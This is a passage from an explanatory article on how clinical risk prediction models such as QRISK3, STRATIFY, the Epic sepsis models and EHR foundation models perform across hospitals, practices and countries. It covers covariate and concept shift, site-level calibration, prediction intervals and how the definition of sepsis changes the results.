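Suppose 80% of the source hospital's patients are simple cases, for which the model is wrong 10% of the time, and 20% are complex cases, for which it is wrong 30% of the time. Its overall error rate is 14%. At the target hospital, half the patients are complex, and the model is wrong for 40% of them and still wrong for 10% of the simple cases, so its overall error rate is 25%. With the target's mix of patients but the source's error rates, the overall rate would be 20%. The change in patient mix (covariate shift) therefore accounts for six of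 the 11 extra percentage points, and the higher error rate for complex cases (concept shift) accounts for five.

The split depends on the order of the steps. If we change the error rates first and the mix of patients second, concept shift accounts for only two points and covariate shift for nine. One solution is to average over all orders, which gives 3.5 and 7.5 points. These averages are called Shapley values.

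*Who experiences large model decay and why?* applied its method to the readmission model, whose accuracy fell by 6.1% when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. For a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new hospital's patients, accuracy fell by 15.4%, apparently because of covariate shift. After the researchers corrected the two hospitals' mismatched counts of emergency visits, they no longer found a significant loss from covariate shift in any subgroup. The covariate shift label had been misleading, because the apparent difference between the hospitals' patients came partly from how the visits were counted.

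A real difference in patients can by itself greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes a readmission model trained on the general patients of a safety-net hospital. When researchers applied the model to patients with heart failure, its accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mainly because of covariate shift. A developer could not have foreseen this drop by comparing the hospital's general patients with the census.

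Another method splits a drop in AUROC into two parts. Researchers calculate what the AUROC would be at the new site if the model's predicted risks for the patients there were exactly right. Any difference between this figure and the original AUROC is due to case mix, and any further difference from the observed AUROC means that the predictions are less valid. Slides from a talk hosted by the health-data research network OHDSI (2021) report results from 158 tests of 108 models on new data. The average AUROC was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in the new data. It would have been 0.68 in the new data if the predicted risks had been correct, so case mix accounted for about two thirds of the drop.

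This gives some support to the concern about unrepresentative patients, but case mix here means the whole spread of predicted risk, not just demographics. The models also made errors on the new data that case mix does not explain. The median calibration slope was 0.64, so the predictions were typically far too extreme.

A model's AUROC can stay the same even when the new population differs from the original one. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a scenario in which the new patients varied more in risk, which raises the AUROC, while the predictors had weaker effects, which lowers it. A statistical test based on the change in AUROC wrongly indicated that the two populations were alike.

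### What stored records can isolate

The main advantage of stored records is that researchers can change the training data and repeat the test. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) describes one such experiment, which provides some of the best evidence for using representative data. Researchers trained a model on data from four hospitals in the American Midwest to predict death in intensive care, then tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. Earlier work had found that performance dropped only slightly in this setting, which is a case of fairly successful transfer. The researchers removed many older patients from the training data to create a larger drop.

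They measured the loss with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death and 0 for survival). Using Shapley values, they attributed 29.5% of the loss to the difference in age. Adding older patients from the Midwest to the training data reduced the loss by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining the model on the 250 Southern patients or on the two groups combined.

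The experiment supports the weak form of the claim for age. If a developer's data contain too few older patients, adding more can improve predictions in another region. However, the researchers created the shortage themselves, and nearly two thirds of the loss in performance remained after they corrected it. They suggested next examining how vital signs differed between the regions among patients of the same age and demographic group.

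Performance can also change within an age group. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that moving a model from community to academic hospitals lowered its AUROC by 0.05 among patients aged 65 or over. One possible reason is that community hospitals admitted more people from nursing homes. Matching the share of older patients would not remove that difference in admissions.

A fuller test of the weak form would use two training samples of equal size from the same hospitals, one matched to the census in race, age and sex and the other deliberately unmatched. Researchers would train the same type of model on each sample and test both models at many other hospitals. Both samples would reflect the same coding and testing habits, so any consistent difference in performance could be attributed to demographics and the illnesses that go with them. None of the experiments described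 here included this comparison.

Even that design could not explain every failure. If patients with the same recorded profile have a higher risk at one hospital, the records may not show whether that hospital's patients were sicker in ways nobody wrote down, received different treatment, or had more of their outcomes recorded.

Stored records can also leak information from after the moment of prediction into a model's inputs. Song and colleagues identified procedures from billing codes because their data lacked the orders that hospital systems hold in real time. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues limited their main analysis to the first 24 hours of intensive care because averages over a whole stay could include later measurements. A model can therefore transfer well between two hospitals' stored records and still do worse in live use at both.

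## Models built on national populations and tested site by site

If a demographic match were enough, a model built on nationally representative records would predict risk accurately at nearly every site in the country. To test this directly, researchers need training data that resemble the nation, whole sites kept out of training, and calibration results for each of those sites. British general practice comes closest to this because its research databases cover hundreds of practices and broadly resemble the national population in age, sex and ethnicity.

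### QRISK3 in English general practice

QRISK3 estimates a person's risk of developing cardiovascular disease (coronary heart disease, a stroke or a mini-stroke) within ten years. English doctors use QRISK scores to decide whom to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The threshold for offering one is a 10% risk. Separate equations for women and men use age, ethnicity, local deprivation, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and a range of illnesses and medications.

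Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, started with all 1,309 English practices that had used the EMIS record system for at least a year. They built the model on 7.89 million patients at 981 randomly chosen practices and tested it on 2.67 million patients at the other 328. The C-statistic, a version of the AUROC for outcomes that develop over time, was 0.88 for women and 0.86 for men.

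This design held out whole practices for testing, but random allocation made the two groups of practices very similar. The match between the training patients and the census is hard to judge because ethnicity was missing for 35% of the women and 40% of the men, and the researchers grouped these patients with White patients. They checked ranking within each practice, but checked calibration only across the whole test population and in subgroups of patients.

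Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2019), in *Do population-level risk prediction models ... reliably predict individual risks?*, investigated what the national figures might not show. They applied QRISK3 to another database, the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), which covers 674 practices and is "broadly representative" of the UK in age, gender and ethnicity. They used the 392 practices with links to hospital and death records, which had 3.6 million eligible patients. They did not check whether this smaller group was still representative.

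The practices differed greatly from one another. In the table below, 5% of practices fall below the low figure and 5% above the high one.

| Patients at each practice | Low (5th percentile) | Middle | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 40.0 | 45.0 | 49.8 |
| White, among those with recorded ethnicity | 48.2% | 92.3% | 98.8% |
| In the most deprived category | 0.0% | 7.6% | 66.3% |
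| Current smokers | 19.9% | 29.2% | 42.7% |
| Severe mental illness on record | 1.9% | 7.2% | 16.4% |
| No body mass index on record | 18.7% | 39.1% | 60.1% |
| No ethnicity on record | 19.6% | 62.5% | 93.9% |

New cases of cardiovascular disease ranged across practices from 0.4 to 1.3 per 100 patients per year. QRISK3 can account for much of that range because it is meant to give higher risks to patients who are older, poorer or smoke. Li and colleagues wanted to know how much practices still differed after the score had accounted for these factors.

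### A multiplier for each practice

Comparing the number of cases at each practice with the number QRISK3 predicts is unreliable where there are few cases. One practice in 20 had 17 cases or fewer, and a practice with 17 cases where QRISK3 predicts 12 may just have had bad luck. Li and colleagues therefore used a random-effects model, which assumes that the practices' true differences follow a bell curve around the average and estimates the width of that curve from all the practices together. The model then pulls each practice's result towards the average, most strongly where there are few cases. By a rough calculation from the spread they found, a practice with 17 cases would keep about a third of its apparent difference, and one with 581 cases would keep about 95%.

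The result is a multiplier, m, for the rate at which a practice's patients develop the disease:

risk at the practice = 1 − (1 − QRISK3 risk)^m

At an average practice, m is 1 and the QRISK3 risk is unchanged. A risk of 10% becomes 13.7% (1 − 0.9^1.4) if m is 1.4, and 7.2% if m is 0.71. Li and colleagues found that 95% of the adjusted risks for patients with a QRISK3 score of 10% lay between 7.2% and 13.7%.

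To see how much of this spread could be due to chance, they simulated 2,000 datasets of the same size in which practices did not truly differ. The logarithm of the multiplier had a standard deviation of about 0.01 in the simulations, compared with 0.17 in the real data. Chance alone would make a 10% risk vary only from about 9.8% to 10.2% across practices.

The differences were large enough to affect treatment. The adjustment moved 19.7% of patients with a QRISK3 score between 8.5% and 9.5% above the 10% threshold for statins. It moved 24.4% of patients with a score between 10.5% and 11.5% to 10% or below. Patients further from the threshold rarely crossed it.

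These results are strong evidence against the claim that a model trained on a census-matched population will work at each site. QRISK3 already includes age, sex and ethnicity, so the multipliers describe differences between patients with the same demographics and recorded risk factors. This is concept shift, and matching the national sample more closely to the census would not remove it.

The multipliers don't show why practices differ. Li and colleagues suggest that practices code and record illness differently, and that their patients may also differ in ways QRISK3 doesn't measure. For example, death rates have long been higher in the north of England than in the south. Practices may also have contributed records from different years, while cardiovascular disease was becoming less common. The range from 7.2% to 13.7% therefore describes recorded disease, and the true risks may vary more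 or less.

### Why the national figures hardly changed

Adding the practice multipliers raised the C-statistic only from 0.850 to 0.852, and the Brier score was 0.067 with or without them. Judged by these figures alone, the practice appears to have made almost no difference.

National calibration can be good because practices with more cases than predicted offset those with fewer, as in the two-hospital example at the start. Ranking hardly changes because patients differ far more than practices do. Suppose one patient has a QRISK3 risk of 2% at a practice with a multiplier of 1.4, and another has a risk of 20% at a practice with a multiplier of 0.71. Their adjusted risks are 2.8% and 14.7%, so the second patient still ranks higher. Within a single practice, the multiplier doesn't change the ranking among women or among men, because it raises or lowers all of their risks together.

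A prediction interval can show the variation between practices. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, calculated the C-statistic of QRISK2, the previous version of the score, at each of 364 practices. The average was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.826 to 0.833. This interval is narrow because it describes only the average, and including more practices makes the estimate of the average more precise. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the result for a new practice would fall, ran from 0.76 to 0.88. Including more practices would not shrink this interval to zero, because the model's true performance differs between practices.

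Riley and colleagues also describe a model for diagnosing blood clots in the deep veins of the leg. Across 12 studies, it predicted 1.02 cases for every one that occurred, which is almost perfect. But in a new population, it might predict as few as 0.38 or as many as 2.72 (the prediction interval).

A change of care setting can cause errors of this kind. Researchers developed the Wells score, another tool for diagnosing these clots, in hospital outpatients, where only 3% of the patients it rated as low risk had a clot. In general practice, 12% did. Riley and colleagues attribute the increase to differences in which patients doctors suspected of having a clot. A census comparison does not cover those differences.

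### Other tests of the QRISK scores

In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, a companion to Li and colleagues' study, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) found another source of error that demographics do not capture. They used CPRD records to build a model with the same inputs as QRISK2, then added more risk factors, the calendar year and the region of England, and changed how they filled in missing values. Among patients with a risk of 9% to 10% in the first model, 95% of the risks in the final version fell between 4.4% and 16.3% for women and between 4.6% and 15.8% for men. All versions had C-statistics between 0.86 and 0.87.

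The calendar year had the largest effect. Among otherwise similar patients, the rate of cardiovascular disease fell by about 4% a year, or about a third over a decade. A model trained on older records could therefore overestimate risk everywhere, even if its training patients had matched the census.

The choice of modelling method also matters. The University of Manchester's *revolutionary algorithms underestimate risk to patients* reports that researchers there found 223,815 patients with a QRISK risk above 7.5%, and that machine-learning models would put 57.8% of them below that level. Many such models do not account for patients who leave a practice before the ten-year prediction period ends. A model that treats these patients as having stayed healthy will underestimate risk. The error would probably be largest at practices where patients move often, such as those near universities.

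*Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* (2026) tested QRISK3 and two other scores on volunteers in the research project UK Biobank. The AUROCs were 0.71 to 0.75 for women and 0.68 to 0.69 for men, and the models tended to overestimate risk. These AUROCs are well below the C-statistics in general practice, but case mix may explain much of the gap, because UK Biobank recruited people aged roughly 40 to 69, whereas QRISK3 covers ages 25 to 84. The volunteers were also healthier than average, which could explain much of the overestimation. The results are for the whole cohort, so they don't show whether the differences between practices have persisted.

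### STRATIFY

The STRATIFY models provide a fuller test because their evaluation includes calibration at practices that supplied no training data. The models predict two problems associated with blood pressure drugs, hyponatraemia (too little sodium in the blood) and hyperkalaemia (too much potassium). In *Developing prediction models for electrolyte abnormalities in patients indicated for antihypertensive therapy*, Wang, Koshiaris and colleagues (2025) trained the models on 1.77 million patients from the same CPRD database that Li and colleagues used. They then tested the models on 3.81 million patients from a sister database, whose practices use different software.

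Both databases are representative of the UK in age, sex and ethnicity. The models were trained only on patients aged 40 or over with a systolic blood pressure between 130 and 179, the group the models are intended for. Ethnicity was missing for 56% of these patients, so nobody could verify that they matched the census exactly. Still, few models are both trained and tested on data from sources so similar to the national population.

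The table below shows the results for ten-year risk. If the ratio of observed to predicted cases is above 1, the model predicted too few cases.

| | Hyponatraemia | Hyperkalaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Observed/predicted cases, average | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 0.98–1.02 | 1.13–1.19 |
| 95% prediction interval for a new practice | 0.64–1.57 | 0.56–2.38 |
| C-statistic, average | 0.80 | 0.69 |
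| 95% prediction interval for a new practice | 0.76–0.84 | 0.63–0.74 |

The hyponatraemia model was almost perfectly calibrated on average. It also ranked patients well, and its C-statistic varied little between practices. Wang and colleagues calculated that using either model to choose whom to monitor would bring more benefit across the test population than monitoring everyone regularly. These are very good results for a health service planning how many blood tests to pay for nationally.

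The results are less reassuring for a single practice. Where the hyponatraemia model predicts 100 cases, a new practice might record between 64 and 157. For hyperkalaemia, the range is 56 to 238. Results varied more among small practices than among large ones, partly by chance, because a practice with few patients has few cases. But these ranges are prediction intervals, which are meant to exclude the chance variation in each practice's result, so they suggest that practices really differ.

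Testing habits may be one reason. Both conditions often cause no symptoms, so a practice that orders more blood tests will find more cases. Over ten years, more than 95% of patients in the training database had their sodium and potassium measured, compared with 80% in the test database. Wang and colleagues consider missed tests a minor limitation, and they did not investigate whether testing explained the differences between practices.

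STRATIFY supports the national reading of the claim and counts against the strong form of the site reading. It doesn't test the weak form, because Wang and colleagues didn't train a second model on unrepresentative data for comparison. Such a model's performance might have varied even more between practices.

### From one health system to the nation

A model can also do well nationally without being trained on national data. In *Predictive models of adverse outcomes of overweight or obesity*, Turchin, Shubina and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models they had trained at a single health system, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The models predict conditions such as heart failure, diabetes, cancer and death in adults with a body mass index of at least 25. The test used linked health records and insurance claims for 437,223 people, a random sample from a database that covers all 50 states.

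Eleven of the 12 models had a C-statistic of at least 0.70, and those for heart failure, chronic kidney disease, knee replacement and death reached 0.82 or 0.83. Calibration was also often good. Turchin and colleagues grouped patients by predicted risk and fitted a straight line to the observed risks. The ideal line would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. For ten-year risk, the intercepts were close to 0 and ten of the 12 slopes were between 0.7 and 1.3. The slope for knee replacement was 1.03.

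The main exception was the model for death, which had a slope of 1.79. Because the intercept was close to 0, patients with a predicted risk of 10% had an observed risk of about 18%. The death rate was 1.4 per 100 people per year in the national data and 0.66 in the original data. Turchin and colleagues recommend recalibrating this model, noting that Massachusetts has one of the lowest death rates in the country. More complete recording of deaths in the national data could also have contributed to the difference.

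The favourable results are some evidence that developers don't always need a national sample. But the Massachusetts patients happened to resemble the test patients in some ways. They were 75.0% White and 52.2% female, compared with 78.8% and 51.9% of the test patients, though they were about three and a half years younger on average. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the models would perform in a very different population. There was also a large error in predicting deaths, even though the two groups had similar shares of White patients and women.

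The test data came from across the country but didn't closely match the census either. In the test data, 1.9% of patients were Asian and 5.6% were Hispanic, compared with 8.6% and 18.7% in the census figures used for Cosmos. Part of the gap may arise because the study included only people above a certain weight, and because 7.6% of patients were of other or unknown race. Turchin and colleagues also excluded anyone without a kidney function test, which probably removed many people who rarely see a doctor. They tested the model on new sites but pooled them, and reported no results by race and no calibration for individual health systems.

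### Why a region is a coarser test than a hospital

Testing a model by region is a step towards testing it by site. *Predicting Future Cardiovascular Adverse Events at Population Scale* (2026), a conference abstract by Gliklich, Deshpande and colleagues, evaluated how well PhenOM, a foundation model from the American company OM1, predicted seven cardiovascular events, including heart attacks and strokes, over the next 12 months. The AUROCs ranged from 0.73 for strokes caused by bleeding to 0.87 for heart failure, and the calibration slopes were close to 1. The 1% of patients with the highest scores had eight to 15 times the average risk, depending on the event. Performance was consistent across US census regions and among adults under and over 65.

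This is encouraging because heart disease and medical care differ between parts of the country, so a model that had learned only one region's patterns would probably do worse in the others.

A model can look well calibrated in all four US census regions but be poorly calibrated at a typical hospital, because each region contains many hundreds of hospitals whose errors can cancel out. Suppose the number of cases at each hospital typically differs from the model's prediction by 20%, sometimes above and sometimes below, for reasons unrelated to the region. If a region has 400 hospitals of equal size, its total will typically be off by only about 1% (20% divided by the square root of 400). Regional results can reveal only errors that many hospitals in a region share.

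OM1's database covers more than 370 million patients, which exceeds the country's population, so like Cosmos it probably includes many people who have died. Gliklich and colleagues did not compare the database with the census, report figures for each region or describe keeping any health systems out of training. They gave no calibration results for individual hospitals.

### Foundation models in the United States and Taiwan

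Moving a model between countries is a harder test, but it matters whether developers retrained the model before testing it in the new country. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained the model EHR-FM on records from more than three million patients in Taiwan and two million in several US states. The Taiwanese records came from the national insurance database, which covers over 99% of the population. The researchers did not compare either group of patients with a census.

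The researchers first translated the 85,245 drug billing codes in Taiwan's insurance system into 3,566 international codes. They then trained the model to predict the next code in a patient's record and fine-tuned it to predict each of 11 diseases a year ahead. The largest version had an average AUROC of 0.922 for US patients and 0.950 for Taiwanese patients. With the threshold set to give false alarms for 1% of people without the disease, it identified 41.5% of future cases in the US data and 73.6% in the Taiwanese data.

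These results show that one method can work well in two very different health systems, but not that a model can move unchanged from one to the other, because both countries supplied training data. As with Curiosity, the researchers split the data by patient at random, so they didn't hold out whole sites. They also reported no calibration results.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues varied the data used in the first stage of training, then fine-tuned a smaller version of the model for US patients each time. The average AUROC was 0.884 without a first stage, 0.898 with Taiwanese records alone, 0.910 with US records alone and 0.912 with both. The Taiwanese dataset contained six billion codes and other data items, while the US dataset contained 100 million, which the model read 60 times over. The US records therefore helped more than a Taiwanese dataset 60 times as large, though the Taiwanese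 records also helped. The experiment can't separate the effect of demographics from differences in disease, treatment and coding. Sun and colleagues also tested EHR-FM on patients from Stanford, but they first gave it labelled examples from Stanford, so this was a test of local adaptation.

The ReClaim study is a better test of moving a model without retraining. In *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the model on US claims from 118 million people with commercial insurance, Medicare or Medicaid. The data were national but left out people without insurance, and the researchers did not compare the data with the census. After training the model to predict more than 1,000 diseases, they applied it to health records from 5,845 patients at Stanford and 113,590 at Yale New Haven Health, a system with five hospitals.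 They converted the records to the format of the claims but describe no further training on either site's patients.

ReClaim's average AUROC was 0.726 at Stanford and 0.697 at Yale, which was 0.028 and 0.059 lower than for the same diseases in held-back claims. These drops are fairly modest for a model that had moved from billing data to hospital records. At both sites, ReClaim still did better on average than the two kinds of model Ma and colleagues compared it with, which they had also trained on the claims. The change of period may have mattered more. In held-back claims, the average AUROC was 0.756 for diseases that appeared up to 2022 and 0.679 for those that appeared from 2023 onwards, although the two sets of diseases were not quite the same.

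Age and sex are unlikely to explain the drop at the two sites, because Ma and colleagues calculated each AUROC among patients of the same sex and ten-year age band, then averaged the results. They attribute the drop partly to differences between claims and health records in how staff code illnesses and when the codes appear. They also note that the diseases were about three times as common among the Stanford patients as in the claims, and one and a half times as common among the Yale patients. These differences could make predicted probabilities far too low even if the model ranks patients well, but they did not report calibration at either site.

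## How deployed models have performed from hospital to hospital

Many American hospitals run prediction models that Epic supplies with its record software, so researchers can compare how the same model performs at different hospitals. Studies of these models also reflect conditions that research databases often leave out, such as how quickly staff draw blood and whether clinicians change their behaviour after an alert.

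These results don't directly test the claim about census-matched training. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic has trained its models on data from a small number of hospitals. If one of these models does badly somewhere, that shows hospitals differ in ways that affect its performance, but a model trained on a national pool such as Cosmos might have done better.

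### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 as a regression equation with the same coefficients for every hospital. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. Patel and colleagues combined the results of three outside studies, covering 922,754 hospital encounters, and found an average AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70).

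Most of those encounters come from nine hospitals in one network, which Lyons and colleagues studied in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2023). Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital:

| Hospital | Encounters | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
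| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

The model was little better than guessing at the largest hospital, and it fell below Epic's range even at the two hospitals where it performed best. Chance can't explain the differences between hospitals, because the confidence intervals extend only about 0.01 to either side of each estimate.

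The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A census comparison covers none of these three features. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. For example, an abnormal white blood cell count is a useful clue in a previously healthy person, but in a patient having chemotherapy, the treatment may have caused it.

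The link between sepsis rates and AUROC depends heavily on two hospitals, A and B. The correlation is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals but only about −0.2 without those two. Hospital H had an unremarkable sepsis rate and the third-lowest AUROC. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effect of sepsis rates from the effects of cancer and other illnesses, which probably occur together.

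How Epic built and tested the model may also explain part of the gap between the company's own figures and the later ones. Wong and colleagues point to its use of antibiotics as an input and to outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria. A score that rises after clinicians have given antibiotics can look accurate without giving them new information. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one earlier study, the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the study counted only predictions made before treatment began.

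An alert may be useful even if its model ranks patients poorly. Dutta and colleagues also describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on this model. They consider that result highly prone to bias. The study used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, and staff looking harder for sepsis may diagnose more of the mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

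### The second version at four health systems

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 still used the first. Wong and colleagues evaluated the second version in 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using live scores from the period just after each system switched to it. The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) each contributed one large academic hospital, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth in Cleveland contributed a safety-net hospital.

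All four systems had tuned the model to their own past patients. To compare them, Wong and colleagues found for each one the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Specificity, in the table below, is the share of encounters without sepsis that the model leaves unflagged.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73% | 79% | 24% | 47% |
| Black | 15% | 5% | 66% | 43% |
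| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |

The model ranked patients at least fairly well everywhere, but the share of cases caught at a given threshold varied between systems. A threshold of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases than it expected, even after tuning the model.

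No hospital did best on every measure. Emory had a much higher AUROC than OHSU, but its clinicians typically got less than two hours' warning, compared with more than ten at OHSU.

Racial make-up did not predict performance well. The model had its lowest AUROC at Michigan, whose shares of Black and White patients were the closest to the national figures. It did much better at Emory, where two thirds of encounters involved Black patients. These results come from four systems that differ in many other ways, so they can't show that a typical racial mix harms a model or that an unusual one helps. Local tuning also makes it harder to connect the results with the original training data.

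Wong and colleagues also compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity within each system. Sepsis was more common among older, male, White and non-Hispanic patients, and the model's performance closely followed each group's sepsis rate. They found no major departures from this pattern that would suggest the model favoured or disadvantaged a group for some other reason. This is reassuring if the claim is read as being about groups, at least for these systems, but it doesn't explain the large differences between systems.

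### Possible reasons for the differences

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that starts before a patient arrives than sepsis that develops during a hospital stay. The two systems with the higher AUROCs had more cases that began in the emergency department. Michigan and OHSU, by contrast, contributed only hospitals that treat complex cases, and these had longer stays and higher sepsis rates.

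The share of patients who go home from the emergency department may also affect the AUROC. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, where 68% of patients went home from the emergency department. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from there. Minor visits are easy to rank as low risk, so including many of them raises the overall figure. The median encounter lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, compared with about 22 hours at Michigan and 30 at OHSU. Part of the higher AUROC at Emory and MetroHealth may therefore come from minor visits, and the model might not rank admitted patients any better there than at Michigan and OHSU.

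The timing of blood tests also made the model's performance differ between hospitals. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, because early scores otherwise vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count came back, which removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 54% of all cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan. A hospital with the same patients as Emory but a slower laboratory could therefore catch fewer cases with the model.

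Some results suggest that one model can serve several kinds of hospital. Dutta and colleagues trained a model on about 250,000 earlier encounters from across Mass General Brigham. Its AUROC was 0.88 at the academic hospitals, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at two very small rural ones. But the training data came from the same health system, so the study didn't test the model at new sites.

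The second version also outperformed the first at all four systems Wong and colleagues studied, where the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version differs in its design and inputs as well as in being tuned locally, and Wong and colleagues had no results for it without tuning, so the comparison can't show how much each change helped. In another study, covering 31,951 hospitalisations, Tuttle and colleagues found that the second version had an AUROC of 0.86, which is within its range at the four systems.

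### How sepsis rates change the number of false alerts

At OHSU, the sepsis alert had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.88, and 6.4% of encounters involved sepsis. In 1,000 such encounters, it would flag about 38 of the 64 with sepsis and about 112 of the 936 without it, for a PPV of about 25%. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 1.8%, an alert with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 11 of the 18 encounters with sepsis and about 118 of the other 982, for a PPV of about 8%. Clinicians would see about 11 false alerts for each true one, compared with about three at OHSU's rate.

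The actual PPV at MetroHealth was 20%, because the model's specificity there was 0.96. That cut false alerts to a third of the number in the example and offset most of the effect of the lower sepsis rate. Michigan had more than twice MetroHealth's sepsis rate but a lower PPV, because the model wrongly flagged 17% of encounters without sepsis.

A hospital needs to know its own sepsis rate and the model's specificity among its own patients to predict how many alerts will be false, and demographics help little in estimating either.

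These figures treat each encounter as one prediction, and measured performance is worse when each score is evaluated as it arrives. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the AUROC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction. The PPV was 14.5% per patient and 4% per prediction, which correspond to about six and 24 false alerts per true alert.

Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern. To find one case of sepsis within four hours of a high score, staff would have had to evaluate 24 alerts at Emory and 69 at Michigan. Over the whole hospital stay, the figures were seven at Emory and eight at Michigan. The gap between the two systems is therefore large or negligible depending on how soon after an alert sepsis must occur to count. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts at every system, but most of the remaining ones would still be false.

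### How the definition of sepsis changes the results

No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the first model, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear whether a patient has sepsis or not". Evaluators have to choose a definition that a computer can apply to the records, and several are in use.

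Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions of sepsis to the same encounters and scores. Sepsis-3, which researchers often use, requires a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. SEP-1, the basis of a federal measure of hospital quality, requires organ dysfunction and signs of inflammation throughout the body. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track sepsis nationally, requires organ dysfunction and a sustained course of antibiotics. The PPVs below are for score thresholds that balance missed cases against false alerts.

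| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Changing only the definition of sepsis moved the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the difference between the best and worst of Wong and colleagues' four systems. Two hospitals that tested the model with different definitions could therefore report very different results even if it worked equally well at both. SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3, which Mass General Brigham had used to train the model, gave the highest PPV.

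This makes older comparisons hard to interpret. Dutta and colleagues cite two studies of the first model. One identified sepsis from billing codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, and the other used a clinical definition based on SEP-1 and found 0.63. The studies took place in different hospitals, so the gap could be due to the definition, the hospital or both. Wong and colleagues' results and the figures for the nine networked hospitals are more useful here because each study compared several sites.

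Even when hospitals all use the Sepsis-3 definition, they still label patients somewhat differently, because the definition depends on clinicians' decisions to order cultures and antibiotics.

In live use, an alert can also change the outcome the model is meant to predict. Suppose the model flags a patient with a mild fever and a recent fall in kidney function. The alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and start antibiotics, and the patient now meets the definition of sepsis. Without the alert, the doctor might have waited, and the model's high score would have counted as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They think the effect was limited, since sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch and clinicians had already been receiving alerts from the first version. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the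 scores from clinicians, and they found an AUROC under Sepsis-3 similar to those at the four systems.

An alert is also less useful if clinicians have already recognised the illness. Wong and colleagues recalculated the AUROC using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. It fell slightly at every system, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, under the Sepsis-3 definition, excluding scores from after culture or antibiotic orders made no difference, but excluding those from after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure of accuracy rose, so some of the drop may reflect a change in which patients and scores remained in the analysis. Still, the result shows how much an evaluation can depend on the cutoff used to exclude later scores.

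### Other Epic models

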